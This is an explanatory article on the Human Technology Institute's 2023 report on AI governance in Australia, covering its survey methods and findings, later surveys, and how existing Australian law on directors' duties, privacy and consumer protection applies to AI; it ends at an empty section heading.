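# The State of AI Governance in Australia (Human Technology Institute, 2023)

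## What is the report, and how was it researched?

*The State of AI Governance in Australia* is a research report on how Australian organisations control the artificial intelligence (AI) they use. Lauren Solomon and Nicholas Davis wrote it, and the Human Technology Institute (HTI) at the University of Technology Sydney published it on 31 May 2023. AI governance means the rules, roles, processes and checks by which an organisation decides how to use AI and who answers for the results. The report is written for company directors and senior executives, whom it calls "corporate leaders". Solomon and Davis wanted to find out what these leaders knew about AI in their own organisations and how they managed it, and to tell them which laws already bound them.

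The report was the first major publication of HTI's AI Corporate Governance Program, which began in September 2022. Solomon, the report's lead author, led the program until April 2024. Davis, a former commercial lawyer and World Economic Forum executive, co-directs HTI.

### Why it appeared in May 2023

Davis explained the reason for the project in a webinar held two days after publication and transcribed in the Human Technology Institute's *Recording* (2023). By Davis's estimate, private companies do about 90% of major AI research and supply more than 95% of the AI applications people meet in daily life, so anyone who wants to know how people are controlling AI has to look at how authority works inside companies. HTI started work about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot did not prompt the project.

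The Human Technology Institute (HTI) released the report six months after ChatGPT became public, when many people were already discussing AI. The day before, AI experts had published an open letter warning of human extinction, and the day after, the Australian government opened a public consultation on regulating AI. Australia had no AI-specific law. Davis said in the webinar that many directors and executives heard the public calls for regulation and concluded that no law applied yet. Solomon disputed that belief in HTI's press release, *Corporate leaders take note* (2023), which lists privacy, consumer protection, anti-discrimination and several other bodies of law that already covered AI systems.

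Australians had also recently seen an automated system cause harm at scale. From 2015, the federal government's Robodebt scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients of owing money. It used a process called income averaging, which compared the incomes people had reported with tax office data (The New Daily, 2023). The process wrongly spread a year's earnings evenly across every fortnight, so a person who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half seemed to have earned wages throughout. *Accountability and justice*, which made the case for a royal commission, puts the illegitimate debts at an estimated $1.73 billion, against about 433,000 people.

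The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) delivered its findings on 7 July 2023, five weeks after HTI's report. Commissioner Catherine Holmes found the scheme "neither fair nor legal", a phrase Albanese quoted the same day in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Holmes recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports a total cost to the government of more than $2.4 billion.

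Robodebt was a government scheme that relied on arithmetic. Sophie Farthing, who heads HTI's Policy Lab, conceded in the webinar that the case had less to do with machine learning than with oversight. That also makes it relevant to companies, because officials ignored serious doubts raised about the scheme's legality, and a board can do the same with any system, however simple or complex.

### Who paid and who helped

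The Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic body, funded the programme. Its "project advisory partners" were KPMG (accounting and consulting), Gilbert + Tobin (corporate law) and Atlassian (software). In *Awareness to Action*, its August 2025 review of the programme, the Human Technology Institute (HTI) thanks the three companies for expertise, legal advice, advisory support and "engagement with company directors". KPMG's Board Leadership Centre partnered with HTI on a series of workshops during the research. Solomon and Davis say they alone are responsible for the report's content.

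All three partners sell something to the organisations that the report addresses. Gilbert + Tobin advises companies on their legal obligations. KPMG sells assurance as an audit firm, and has since published an article for boards on the "critical role of assurance" in building confidence in AI systems (KPMG, 2026). Atlassian launched its own AI features, called Atlassian Intelligence, in 2023 (CXOToday, *The 'Responsible Technology Review Template' serves as a guide for companies*). HTI advised Atlassian on a tool for reviewing the responsible use of AI (Human Technology Institute, *HTI partners with Atlassian on tool to promote companies' responsible AI use*), and KPMG was later the subject of one of the programme's case studies. HTI now offers tailored advice and custom training on AI governance. Its current programme page still lists Gilbert + Tobin and Atlassian as partners, but no longer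 KPMG (Human Technology Institute, *AI Corporate Governance Program*).

Apart from the funder, every organisation close to the report stands to gain when boards decide they need help with AI, and Solomon and Davis concluded that boards do need help. This is not evidence that a partner shaped a finding. The choice of workshop participants is a more practical worry, because directors whom a large consulting firm can invite probably sit on the boards of larger companies than most directors do, and they may have thought more about AI.

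### What counts as AI, and what counts as harm

Solomon and Davis define AI broadly. The systems Davis discussed in the webinar range from chatbots, recruitment and marketing tools, and route mapping and optimisation to cameras that read number plates in a car park. A broad definition suits a report about legal duties because most of the laws in question are technology-neutral, meaning they apply to what an organisation does, whatever technique it uses. A bank that discriminates faces the same legal trouble whether it uses a spreadsheet or a neural network. The broad definition is a drawback for the survey, though, because it counts more organisations as AI users, and a director who thinks only of ChatGPT will answer differently from one who remembers the fraud filter in the payments system.

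The report's account of danger relies on a distinction between harm and risk, which Davis credited to Solomon. A *harm* happens to a person or a group. It is often irreversible, and money rarely makes up for it. A *risk*, as Solomon and Davis use the word, is something an organisation faces. It may lie well in the future, and it can usually be quantified. Solomon worried that when people use "risk" for both, they stop discussing the injured person. HTI divides the risks to organisations into commercial, reputational and regulatory risks, and a single failure can cause all three. Davis's example was Tessa, a chatbot that a US eating-disorder helpline planned to use in place of its staff. The helpline shut Tessa down within days, after it gave answers that put users in danger. The users bore the harm, while the helpline had a service that did not work, possible legal exposure and very bad headlines.

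Davis also found that the policymakers and corporate leaders HTI spoke to had no organising idea of how AI goes wrong, only long lists of bad outcomes. So Solomon and Davis sorted harms by where they come from:

- **System failure.** The system does not do its job. It may perform badly, break down, leak data, or make errors that fall more heavily on one group of people. HTI's examples include credit scores biased by gender.
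- **Malicious or misleading deployment.** The system works, and its operator uses it to deceive or attack. Davis cited Trivago, the hotel-comparison site, whose algorithm misled consumers and cost them money.
- **Overuse, inappropriate or reckless use.** The system works and nobody means to deceive, but the use itself does damage or was never warranted. HTI's examples include excessive facial recognition that wears away privacy.

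Sorting harms this way is useful because each source calls for a different check. Testing a system before launch will catch many failures, but not a system that does exactly what a dishonest or careless operator wants. In that case, somebody has to ask whether to use the system at all. Davis thought Australian law was weakest on the last group, and gave the example of a shop that matches every number plate in its car park against customers' store cards. Some harms could fit more than one group. Robodebt could count as a system failure, because it produced false debts, or as reckless use, because the averaging worked as its designers intended.

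### The five strands of research

HTI drew its evidence from a survey, workshops, interviews, legal analysis and desk research. These methods differ considerably in what readers can conclude from them.

Nearly all the report's own percentages come from a survey of 268 directors and executives that HTI ran between December 2022 and April 2023. The answers reflect what leaders believed about their organisations and were willing to report, which may differ from what the organisations did. For example, an executive who does not know that a supplier has built AI into the recruitment software cannot report it. The survey opened within weeks of ChatGPT's release and ran for about five months, so its totals combine answers from people who had barely heard of generative AI with answers from people who had been using it for months.

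It is also unclear whether HTI was counting people or organisations. The respondents were individuals, but HTI reports some results as shares of "Australian organisations", including the headline figure for how many use AI or plan to. Two directors of the same company could both have answered, and a professional director may sit on several boards. In the webinar, Davis defined corporate leaders as people who lead organisations "using or planning to use AI systems". That definition presumably fits the interviews better than the survey, because if HTI had applied it to everyone surveyed, the share using or planning to use AI would have been 100% rather than about two-thirds.

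Fifty directors took part in the workshops. Workshops are useful for learning how directors reason about a subject when prompted, what they ask each other, and what they want from management. But they are a poor measure of how common a view is, because participants influence one another and fifty is a small sample.

The interviews, with 30 leaders at organisations that use AI, are the best source on how governance worked from day to day. Close questioning allowed Davis to describe arrangements that few questionnaires would capture, such as the company where everyone asks the same knowledgeable colleague whether an AI project should go ahead. HTI chose these organisations because they use AI, so the interviews can't show how many others do. This somewhat weakens Davis's comment in the webinar that, on closer inspection, every organisation turned out to be using AI.

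Unlike the survey findings, the legal analysis does not depend on who responded. Solomon and Davis set out which existing statutes and duties apply to AI, with legal advice from Gilbert + Tobin, and any lawyer can check their reading against the law. The desk research adds context from abroad and from other organisations' surveys. In the webinar, Davis presented global data from the consulting firm McKinsey and said it agreed with HTI's own results, which is reassuring but adds no new evidence about Australia.

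### What the authors did not disclose

Solomon and Davis do not explain how they found the 268 respondents, how many people they invited, or how many declined. They also do not give the mix of industries and company sizes or print the questionnaire. HTI published a shorter *Insight Summary* on 8 November 2023, but its *Advancing AI Corporate Governance in Australia* describes the summary as a "quick guide" for corporate leaders, a format meant to condense the findings rather than document the method.

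How HTI recruited its respondents matters more than how many it surveyed. If HTI had drawn the 268 leaders at random, its percentages would have a margin of error of about six points either way. HTI put some questions only to people whose organisations were already using AI, and the margin for those would be wider, at around ten points if a hundred people answered. But these margins apply only to random samples, and without knowing how HTI recruited people, we can't tell how closely the respondents resemble Australian corporate leaders in general.

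The survey may overstate both how many Australian organisations were using AI in early 2023 and how well the average one governed it. People who agree to answer questions about AI governance are likely to be more interested in AI than their peers, and if HTI recruited through its partners' contacts, they are also likely to come from bigger firms. Both would raise the figures for AI use, and probably those for governance too, since large and interested organisations are the most likely to have policies and specialist staff. This is a guess, and it is harder to test without the questionnaire, because the wording of a question about whether a company has a "governance system" can easily change the result by more than six points.

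The number of participants varies between HTI's documents. The survey, workshops and interviews add up to 348 people. The press release gives "more than 300", which could be rounded down or could allow for people who took part more than once, since a director who filled in the survey might also have come to a workshop. *Awareness to Action*, two years later, gives 400 directors and executives for the surveys, interviews and workshops of the programme's first phase, without explaining the extra fifty or so. These totals describe how many people HTI consulted, while the survey percentages are based on 268 people at most.

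## How far did governance lag behind AI use, and what did leaders know?

Of the leaders HTI surveyed, 64% reported that their organisation was using AI or planning to: 37% said it used AI in limited ways, 8% said it used AI across several functions, and 19% said it only had plans. So fewer than half of the respondents, about 120 people, could describe how their organisation governed AI that it already had.

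The report's opening pages overstate the survey's finding that 64% of Australian organisations use or plan to use AI. The figure is "more than two-thirds" in the foreword and "at least two-thirds" in the executive summary, but two-thirds is 66.7%. The Human Technology Institute wrote "around two-thirds" in its press release and "almost two-thirds", which is accurate, on its project page, *The State of AI Governance in Australia* (2023). The error doesn't change any of the report's conclusions, but anyone quoting the survey should use 64%.

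The project page lists the five most common areas of use: customer service, marketing and sales, clerical and administrative work, human resources, and the development of products and services. Three of the five directly affect customers, staff or job applicants. Davis said in the Human Technology Institute's *State of AI Governance in Australia Webinar* (2023) that directors mostly hoped these systems would improve customer experience, while executives mostly hoped they would make processes more efficient. Davis thought the difference mattered for governance because the risk an organisation will accept depends on what it hopes to gain.

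### What leaders reported about governance

Governance was much rarer than use. Only 10% of respondents reported an AI strategy, a document that sets out why an organisation uses AI, where, and how much risk it accepts. Organisations with no plans for AI have little need for a strategy, but even if every strategy belonged to the 64% that used AI or planned to, only about one in six of those organisations had one. Davis said boards asked for an AI strategy more than anything else, because directors could not see one and felt they needed it to do their job.

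AI ethics principles, which are voluntary statements of values such as fairness or transparency, were nearly as rare. Only 14% of executives and 13% of directors reported having them. Risk assessments appeared more common, as 46% of current users, or about 55 people, said they had one. In the webinar, though, Davis said about a third of current users had any kind of assessment or governance system. This is odd, because the broader category should be at least as large, but perhaps his figure came from a different question.

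Only 43% of respondents were confident in their key staff. Many leaders told Davis that they had a good data and analytics group, but that their procurement and human resources teams, senior managers and board did not know how to judge an AI project or fit it into the organisation's plans.

Directors and executives disagreed most about the risk register, the formal list of an organisation's identified risks and who manages them. Among directors, 35% said AI was on it, compared with 12% of executives. Even if only 60 people in each group had answered, a 23-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance in a random sample.

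The directors may have been wrong. Executives work with the register, while a director who remembers a board discussion of AI may assume that somebody recorded the risk. But both groups could have been right. A board usually sees a short list of strategic risks, where AI might appear as a threat from competitors, while an executive checking an operational register finds no entry for the recruitment software. HTI also didn't match directors with executives from the same companies. The directors may have come from larger organisations, and those who sit on several boards are more likely to have seen AI on at least one register. The survey can't separate these explanations. A mistaken board would be the most worrying, since directors who think management has listed a risk have less reason to ask about it.

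### What the interviews turned up

The interviews and workshops make the first explanation more plausible. About three-quarters of the directors HTI interviewed were unaware of what their organisation was doing with AI or unsure of the details, compared with about a quarter of the executives. HTI conducted only 30 interviews, so these fractions represent few people, but the difference is large, and one would expect executives to know more because they are closer to the work.

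Of the 80 leaders HTI spoke to in interviews and workshops, four (5%) described a structured system for governing AI, whereas 46% of current users in the survey reported doing a risk assessment. The two figures measure different things, as a company can assess the risks of one project without having a system for all of them. Still, HTI had chosen the interviewees because their organisations used AI, so this group should have been ahead of most. Solomon and Davis concluded that the survey figures were optimistic.

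Davis's examples help to explain how so many people could tick "yes". Some of Australia's biggest corporations recorded AI risks and controls in an Excel spreadsheet. Other companies sent AI proposals through unsuitable IT approval processes, or to legal and privacy teams with no training in AI. Many relied on one knowledgeable colleague, an arrangement Davis called "guru-led governance" and found even at one of the world's biggest technology companies. A leader in any of these organisations could truthfully report that somebody assesses the risks. But a guru can be wrong, go on leave or resign, and may have no power to stop a project that a senior manager wants.

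None of these arrangements covers shadow AI, meaning tools that employees use for work without authorisation and without their leaders' knowledge. About half of the people who told Davis they used generative AI at work had not told their bosses. Davis compared this with about 30% in research from February 2023. People understandably kept quiet, because the tools saved them hours, they weren't sure they were allowed to use them, and they suspected they would be given more work if they finished early.

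Directors and executives also lacked a good understanding of how their organisations used outside suppliers' services that contained AI. A company may buy payroll or recruitment software without AI and receive AI features in a later update, without anyone proposing an AI project for the company's AI expert or legal team to consider.

Solomon and Davis also argue that ethics principles do little on their own. A commitment to fairness does not determine who tests a hiring tool, which groups they compare, how large a difference is too large, or who can switch the tool off. Without those decisions, staff can agree with every principle and carry on as before. The Human Technology Institute heard a similar concern at a January 2024 symposium of about 90 business, government and civil society figures. A number of organisations had adopted principles, policies and committees, but fewer had put them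 into practice through clear accountability, working controls or monitoring.

### The experience effect

Solomon and Davis noticed that leaders' views of AI risk seemed to change with experience. Respondents who were new to AI mostly rated its risks as low to moderate. Those whose organisations used it heavily were split between very low and very high ratings, with few in between. Davis called this a positive finding. Governments were considering risk-based regulation, which puts heavier duties on more dangerous uses, and the split suggested to Davis that experienced organisations could tell dangerous uses from harmless ones.

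Experts who commented on the work offered less comfortable explanations for the low ratings. The ratings might have come from technical teams who had built the systems and grown complacent about them. One commentator suggested the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Here, those people would know the technology well but not what it could do to customers or staff. Davis also suggested poor communication, having often met data teams who wanted help explaining their systems to senior management. If complacency explains the low ratings, organisations that classify their own systems will put dangerous ones in the low-risk category.

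The survey is far too small to settle whether the experience effect is real. Heavy users made up 8% of 268 respondents, or about 21 people. That averages about four people per point on a five-point scale, and one person changing an answer would move the result by almost five percentage points. Solomon and Davis concede in an endnote that the sample is small. Also, if each leader gave a single rating for a whole organisation, two camps would show only that different leaders disagreed, not that any one of them could sort risky systems from safe ones. The experience effect is an interesting hypothesis, and Davis suggested running the exercise again.

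### How many organisations were really using AI?

The 64% may be too low, because leaders can't report AI use they don't know about. In its 2025 review of the programme, the Human Technology Institute wrote that most of the 268 leaders were unaware of where and how their organisations were using AI. But the survey also probably over-represented leaders with an interest in AI, which could make the figure too high.

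Official statistics suggest that over-reporting was the bigger problem, at least if the figure is meant to describe Australian organisations in general. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Characteristics of Australian Business* (2026) reports that 1% of businesses used AI in 2021–22 and 12% in 2024–25. One line in the release dates the 1% to 2022–23, which would overlap with HTI's survey, but 2021–22 is almost certainly right. The rest of the text uses that year, and the bureau alternated its topics, covering digital technology in 2021–22 and innovation the year after. There is therefore no official figure for the months of HTI's survey.

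Company size explains only part of the difference. Among businesses with 200 or more employees, AI use rose from 9% to 35% over the same period, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25*, which draws on a survey of nearly 7,000 businesses. Use rose from 3% to 22% among medium-sized businesses and reached about 11% among smaller ones. Even the 35% for large businesses, recorded well after ChatGPT's arrival, is lower than the 45% of HTI's respondents who said in early 2023 that their organisations already used AI.

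The official figures may be too low. The Australian Bureau of Statistics gave businesses a list of technologies, including AI, and asked them to tick the ones they used. In 2021–22, 1% ticked AI, but 18% said they used predictive analysis to plan their activities. Some of that was surely ordinary spreadsheet work, but some would count as AI under HTI's broad definition. The share reporting predictive analysis then fell to 6% in 2024–25, while reported AI use rose twelvefold. It's more likely that the questions, or people's understanding of them, had changed than that so many businesses gave up forecasting. The bureau had already reworked its list of technologies for 2021–22, according to its *Characteristics of Australian Business* (2023).

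A count of businesses also gives a two-person mortgage broker the same weight as the Commonwealth Bank, which has more than 2,000 machine-learning models in operation, so it is a poor guide to how many customers or workers AI affects. Wording and sampling can also change the results substantially. The Australia Today's *Nearly half of Aussie small businesses now using artificial intelligence* reports that 41% of small and medium-sized firms are "adopting" AI. That figure, from a quarterly tracker that the government's National AI Centre runs with the research firm Fifth Quadrant, is nearly twice the bureau's figure for medium-sized businesses and almost four times its figure for smaller ones. HTI's 64% is best read as describing organisations whose leaders were interested enough in AI to answer questions about it.

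### Did governance catch up?

HTI's figure of 10% seems at first to contradict the Responsible AI Index. Fifth Quadrant also produces this recurring survey, which scores organisations on how responsibly they use AI. The Gradient Institute's *The Responsible AI Index report has launched* reports that 51% of more than 400 organisations had an AI strategy in the 2021 edition. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) puts the figure at about 90%. Taken together with HTI's 10%, these figures make it appear that AI strategies became much rarer and then almost universal within about three years.

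That did not happen. For the 2024 index, Fifth Quadrant surveyed 413 people who ran or strongly influenced AI strategy at organisations that had at least 20 employees and were already using or introducing AI. People in charge of AI strategy will rarely say they don't have one. The 90% also includes 41% whose strategy covered only some divisions. HTI surveyed company directors and executives in general. Many had no AI to plan for, and some may not have known about their organisation's strategy.

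The index is more informative about what organisations did. In 2024, 27% of these AI-using organisations had assigned responsible AI use to named roles, 26% had a committee for AI risk or governance, and 25% monitored outcomes for customers or employees. Only 18% had checked a vendor's claims about its AI's performance, and 69% had no plans to. This fits HTI's finding that leaders had little oversight of the AI they bought in. While 78% of organisations believed they were using AI responsibly, only 29% had put the corresponding practices in place. HTI cites this contrast in its 2025 review.

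A year later, little had changed. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) reports an average score of 43 out of 100 among 418 decision makers, down from 44. The share of organisations in the top category, "Leading", rose from 8% to 12%. The one-point fall is weak evidence that governance got worse, because the list of practices had grown from 38 to 45, which could have lowered scores. Scores from before 2024 can't show the longer trend because Fifth Quadrant changed how it calculated them that year.

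The 2025 index also offers some of the best later support for what Solomon and Davis wrote about principles. In the weakest category, "Emerging", 79% of organisations had an AI strategy and 81% had adopted AI standards or guidelines. Yet only 19% had adopted each of the group's two most common responsible-AI practices, which were explaining how their systems reach decisions and tracking versions. The scoring is also generous, because Fifth Quadrant gives two points for a practice in place and one for a practice that is only planned. An organisation that planned all 45 practices and had started none would score 50, enough for the "Implementing" category.

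The Governance Institute of Australia, a professional body for people who work in governance and risk, surveyed a more mixed group of 344 respondents for its *2025 AI Deployment and Governance Survey Report* (2025). Nearly nine in ten said their organisation used AI, though nearly half said it did so in only one business function. This adoption figure probably has the same bias as HTI's. Some 64% of organisations had not yet offered any AI training, and 93% of those who answered the question could not measure the return on their AI projects effectively. The report also describes software updates that added AI to existing products without notice. Some businesses took older systems offline because they could not switch the new features off.

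By late 2025, some of the directors responsible for controlling shadow AI, or unauthorised AI use, were using it themselves. The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) interviewed chairs, directors and experts for *AI use by directors and boards* (2025). Boards were cautious about using AI for their own work, and used it less than individual directors did unofficially. Obstacles to official use included legal risks, restrictive internal policies and directors' frequent lack of access to the company's own AI systems. The AICD's *Using AI on board papers* reports that directors are already using Claude and Microsoft Copilot to sort through board papers and draft questions, often before their board has a policy on it. This research covers how directors use AI, while HTI's covered how they oversee it, so it can't show whether oversight improved.

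In 2025, HTI judged that governance maturity was rising but had yet to pass "the inflection point". At workshops with more than 200 directors and executives in late 2024, it had found widespread interest and a better understanding of AI's risks. Larger organisations had invested heavily in governance, but many firms were still at an early stage, which HTI attributed partly to uncertainty about good practice. The workshop participants were probably keener than most, so the improvement among leaders in general may have been smaller.

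There is little new Australian evidence on governance from 2026. Jeffrey Tobias, an adjunct professor at UNSW Business School, asserts that almost no Australian board governs AI well. His article, *Why boards need AI agents (before agents need them)*, cites a McKinsey survey in which only about 30% of organisations had reached meaningful maturity in governing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. That figure is not specific to Australia. Fifth Quadrant's *AI Governance*, an article for boards and executives, relies on the 2025 index. The Bureau of Statistics' June 2026 release measures whether businesses use AI but not how they control it. The bureau plans to ask more about AI adoption and use in its 2026–27 survey.

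## Which legal duties did the report say already applied, and has that held up?

Solomon and Davis rejected the idea that AI in Australia was a legal "Wild West", because technology-neutral law already covered it. They still expected reform, and did not claim that existing law protected people well enough. Their claim that existing law applies to AI has held up well, but regulators and ministers have argued ever since about whether it gives people enough protection.

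### What directors owe personally

Some of the law binds directors as well as their companies. Section 180 of the Corporations Act 2001 requires a director to act with the care and diligence that a reasonable person would use in the same position, at a company in the same circumstances. The test is objective, so a director who knew nothing about the company's AI, like many of those HTI interviewed, may still be in breach if a reasonable director would have asked about it. How much a director must ask depends on the company. A bank that uses AI to score every loan applicant needs closer supervision than a timber yard with a chatbot on its website.

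Section 180 also includes the business judgment rule, which protects directors who make honest mistakes. To qualify, they must decide in good faith, have no personal interest in the matter, inform themselves as far as they reasonably think appropriate, and rationally believe the decision is good for the company. The rule only covers decisions, so it doesn't protect a board that has never discussed AI.

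Section 181 requires directors to act in good faith in the company's best interests and for a proper purpose. Ignorance of AI alone is unlikely to breach it. A director who pushed the company to buy a recruitment tool because he owned shares in the supplier would be much more likely to breach it. Courts can fine directors who breach either section and ban them from managing companies.

A company's breach of the law can also lead to a case against its directors, which is called "stepping stone" liability. The leading example is *Cassimatis*. Emmanuel and Julie Cassimatis ran Storm Financial, which advised clients to borrow heavily and invest in shares. Some of these clients were near retirement and had little income and few assets. The Federal Court found that the company had broken the law by giving them unsuitable advice, and that reasonable directors would have foreseen and prevented this.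 It fined the Cassimatises $70,000 each and banned them from managing companies for seven years. An appeal court upheld the finding in 2020, by two judges to one.

The same reasoning could apply to a lender whose credit-scoring tool marks down women:

1. The lender breaches discrimination law.
2. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, shows that the breach exposed the lender to foreseeable harm, such as penalties, lawsuits or lost customers.
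3. ASIC also shows that a reasonable director would have done something these directors did not do, such as asking for test results before launch.

The last two steps matter most, because directors' liability for a company's breach always depends on whether they took reasonable care.

### The argument from cyber security

Solomon and Davis had no Australian ruling on directors and AI to cite, so they drew on a cyber security case. In *ASIC v RI Advice* (2022), the Federal Court declared that RI Advice, a financial advice company, had breached its licence obligations by failing to manage its cyber risks adequately. Its advisers had suffered repeated cyber attacks, including one in which an intruder had access for months to a server holding clients' personal information. No statute specified which passwords or backups the company had to use, but a general duty to manage risk was enough to establish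 the breach. Solomon and Davis argued that the same reasoning extends to AI.

This is a sensible inference, but *RI Advice* was not a ruling on AI. The case was also against a company, not its directors, and concerned duties that come with a financial services licence. The two sides had agreed on the outcome, so the judge did not have to resolve a dispute about how far those duties reach. Joe Longo, then ASIC's chair, made the same comparison in *We're not there yet* (Longo, 2024), a speech at an HTI symposium. He said it was "certainly not a stretch" to apply the reasoning to AI, but he was talking about licensed financial firms. For a retailer without a licence, *RI Advice* is only a hint of what a court might consider reasonable care.

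ASIC has since stated its view of directors' duties more directly. In an October 2024 report, it said these duties extend to "the adoption, deployment and use of AI", and that directors should know how their companies use AI and how much they themselves rely on information it produces. This is the regulator's interpretation of the law, and a court could disagree.

No Australian court appears to have found a director in breach of duty over a company's use of AI. The closest judicial comments are in *ASIC v Bekier*, a 2026 case about the directors and officers of the casino company Star Entertainment. AICD's *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026), which HTI co-wrote, quotes Justice Michael Lee as seeing nothing inherently objectionable in directors using AI to help with board papers. He worried that they would quietly come to rely on machine summaries without an agreed policy. His remarks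 concern how directors do their own reading, not how they supervise a company's use of AI, such as a lender's scoring tool.

### Six areas of law that bind the organisation

Solomon and Davis also set out six areas of law that apply to organisations. The table gives the main duty in each area and an example of how AI could lead to a breach.

| Area | Main duty | Example involving AI |
|---|---|---|
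| Privacy | Handle personal information lawfully, from collection to destruction | A shop scans customers' faces without properly telling them |
| Consumer protection | Do not mislead customers or treat them unconscionably | A chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a faulty fridge can't be returned |
| Cyber security | Manage cyber risks and, in some sectors, report incidents | An attacker corrupts the data used to train a bank's fraud filter |
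| Anti-discrimination | Do not disadvantage people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected attribute | A hiring tool trained on past appointments marks down women |
| Negligence | Take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to people owed a duty of care | A health chatbot gives dangerous advice about dieting |
| Work health and safety | Keep workers and others safe, so far as is reasonably practicable | Rostering software sets a pace that injures warehouse staff |

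The duties overlap. An employer could breach privacy law as well as discrimination law if it fed applicants' personal information into the hiring tool without a lawful basis. The duties also have gaps, such as the Privacy Act's continuing exemption for many small businesses.

The list has grown since 2023, with the AICD and HTI guide adding copyright, climate reporting and industrial relations. Under the Fair Work Act and most workplace agreements, bringing in AI will often count as a "major workplace change" if it significantly affects employees' jobs, and the employer must then consult them. A board could test a system thoroughly for bias and security and still breach this duty by deciding everything before telling employees.

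### How the Trivago case worked

The Trivago case shows how an old legal rule can apply to an algorithm. Trivago's website compares prices for the same hotel room on different booking sites, and its Australian television advertisements presented the site as a way to find the cheapest rate. For each hotel, the website displayed one offer much more prominently than the others, and many people would have taken it for the best deal.

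An algorithm chose the most prominent offer, giving a lot of weight to how much each booking site would pay Trivago when a user clicked. A site could therefore beat a cheaper offer by paying more per click. Trivago's own data showed that the most prominent offer was not the cheapest in about two-thirds of listings. Trivago also showed crossed-out prices next to its offers. Some of these were for a more luxurious room at the same hotel, which made the saving look bigger than it was.

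The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the consumer regulator, sued Trivago in 2018. Computer experts explained the ranking system to the Federal Court, but the legal question was simply whether Trivago's conduct would lead ordinary consumers into error. The regulator didn't need to prove that anyone at Trivago meant to deceive, or that the ranking counted as AI. The court ruled against Trivago in January 2020, and in April 2022 ordered it to pay $44.7 million.

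The case strongly supports the argument that existing law applies, but it is less encouraging about how well that law protects people. The misleading rankings dated from late 2016, more than five years before the penalty. The case also depended on a regulator with the money and expertise to analyse a ranking algorithm, something a traveller who had overpaid by $40 would never do.

In a more recent case about how a company sells AI, the ACCC alleged in October 2025 that Microsoft had misled roughly 2.7 million Australian customers about subscription options and price rises after adding its Copilot assistant to Microsoft 365. The ACCC and ASIC have also warned businesses about "AI-washing", or exaggerating what a product's AI can do. Both are familiar problems in consumer law and don't need a special rule for AI.

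### Does existing law prevent harm?

In his January 2024 speech, Longo insisted that AI was already regulated and said ASIC was willing to test the limits of its powers. ASIC was already suing the insurer IAG in a case that involved a pricing model, which ASIC believed had contributed to customers missing out on the full benefit of advertised loyalty discounts.

Longo then asked, "is this enough?" His example was a person struggling to pay bills whose credit score depends on an opaque and accidentally biased model. That person may never learn that the lender used AI. If they do, they won't know whether to blame the developer or the lender, and the lender may be unable to tell whether bias caused the decision. A law against such discrimination can do little to stop it if nobody discovers the breach. Longo thought current laws might be enough to punish misconduct but not to prevent the harm.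 He was also worried about speed. ChatGPT took two months to reach 100 million users, whereas the Fair Work Ombudsman, the workplace regulator, took two years to decide whether Uber drivers were employees.

The federal government had reached a similar view two weeks earlier, after a public consultation that closed in August 2023. In its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), it accepted that businesses using AI were already subject to privacy, corporations, anti-discrimination and other laws. But it concluded that existing laws "likely do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur", and that the response after harm occurs also needs work.

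People who made submissions had identified at least ten bodies of law that might need updating or clarifying. It was unclear, for instance, whether someone who used AI to make a deepfake could be liable for misleading conduct. The submitters broadly agreed that voluntary commitments from companies weren't enough, but disagreed on the remedy. Industry groups mostly wanted to strengthen existing laws, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new ones. The government said it would consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses, where harm can be hard or impossible to reverse.

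Solomon and Davis had never argued that existing law was sufficient, so neither Longo nor the government contradicted them. A company can't treat legal compliance as proof that its AI is safe, and directors who waited for a regulator to complain would often learn of a problem too late.

How well existing law has held up also varies by area. In 2025 the Treasury reviewed the Australian Consumer Law and found that, together with other relevant laws, it could broadly adapt to AI-enabled goods and services. That is plausible for a misleading advertisement, which anyone can see, but harder to believe for a biased credit score, because the applicant can't compare it with anybody else's.

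### What has changed in privacy and workplace law

Two privacy reforms that were proposals when Solomon and Davis wrote are now law. Since June 2025, people have been able to sue over a serious invasion of their privacy, which could include one carried out with AI. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program uses personal information to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people.

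According to Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, the privacy regulator's guidance makes clear that the disclosure rule still applies when a human reviews the output. Companies that call their AI "decision support" may therefore still have to disclose it. But the rule only partly solves Longo's problem of the applicant who doesn't know that the lender used AI. A privacy policy describes the kinds of decisions in which a company uses programs, but the lender doesn't have to tell a particular applicant that a program turned her down, or why.

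Two facial recognition cases that were unresolved in May 2023 have since led to decisions. Bunnings, a hardware chain, had scanned the faces of people entering dozens of stores and compared them with a list of people it considered a threat. The Privacy Commissioner found in 2024 that this broke the law. In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal upheld Bunnings' use of the technology to deal with serious crime and protect people in its stores, but faulted how the company had informed customers. In September 2025 the commissioner found that Kmart, a department store, had breached the Privacy Act by using facial recognition in 28 stores to catch refund fraud.

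These cases support Solomon and Davis's view that existing law applies, since the commissioner and the tribunal both applied the Privacy Act to Bunnings' cameras. But the commissioner and the tribunal disagreed about the result, and the tribunal ruled more than seven years after Bunnings began scanning. In 2018, knowing that the Privacy Act was technology-neutral would have done little to help a board work out whether it could lawfully use facial recognition.

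The general workplace safety duty already covered the rostering software in the table, but in 2026 the New South Wales parliament added a specific duty to protect workers, so far as is reasonably practicable, from health and safety risks that arise when a digital system allocates their work. The new duty makes it much harder for an employer to claim that no one had considered software a safety risk.

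### From guardrails to standards

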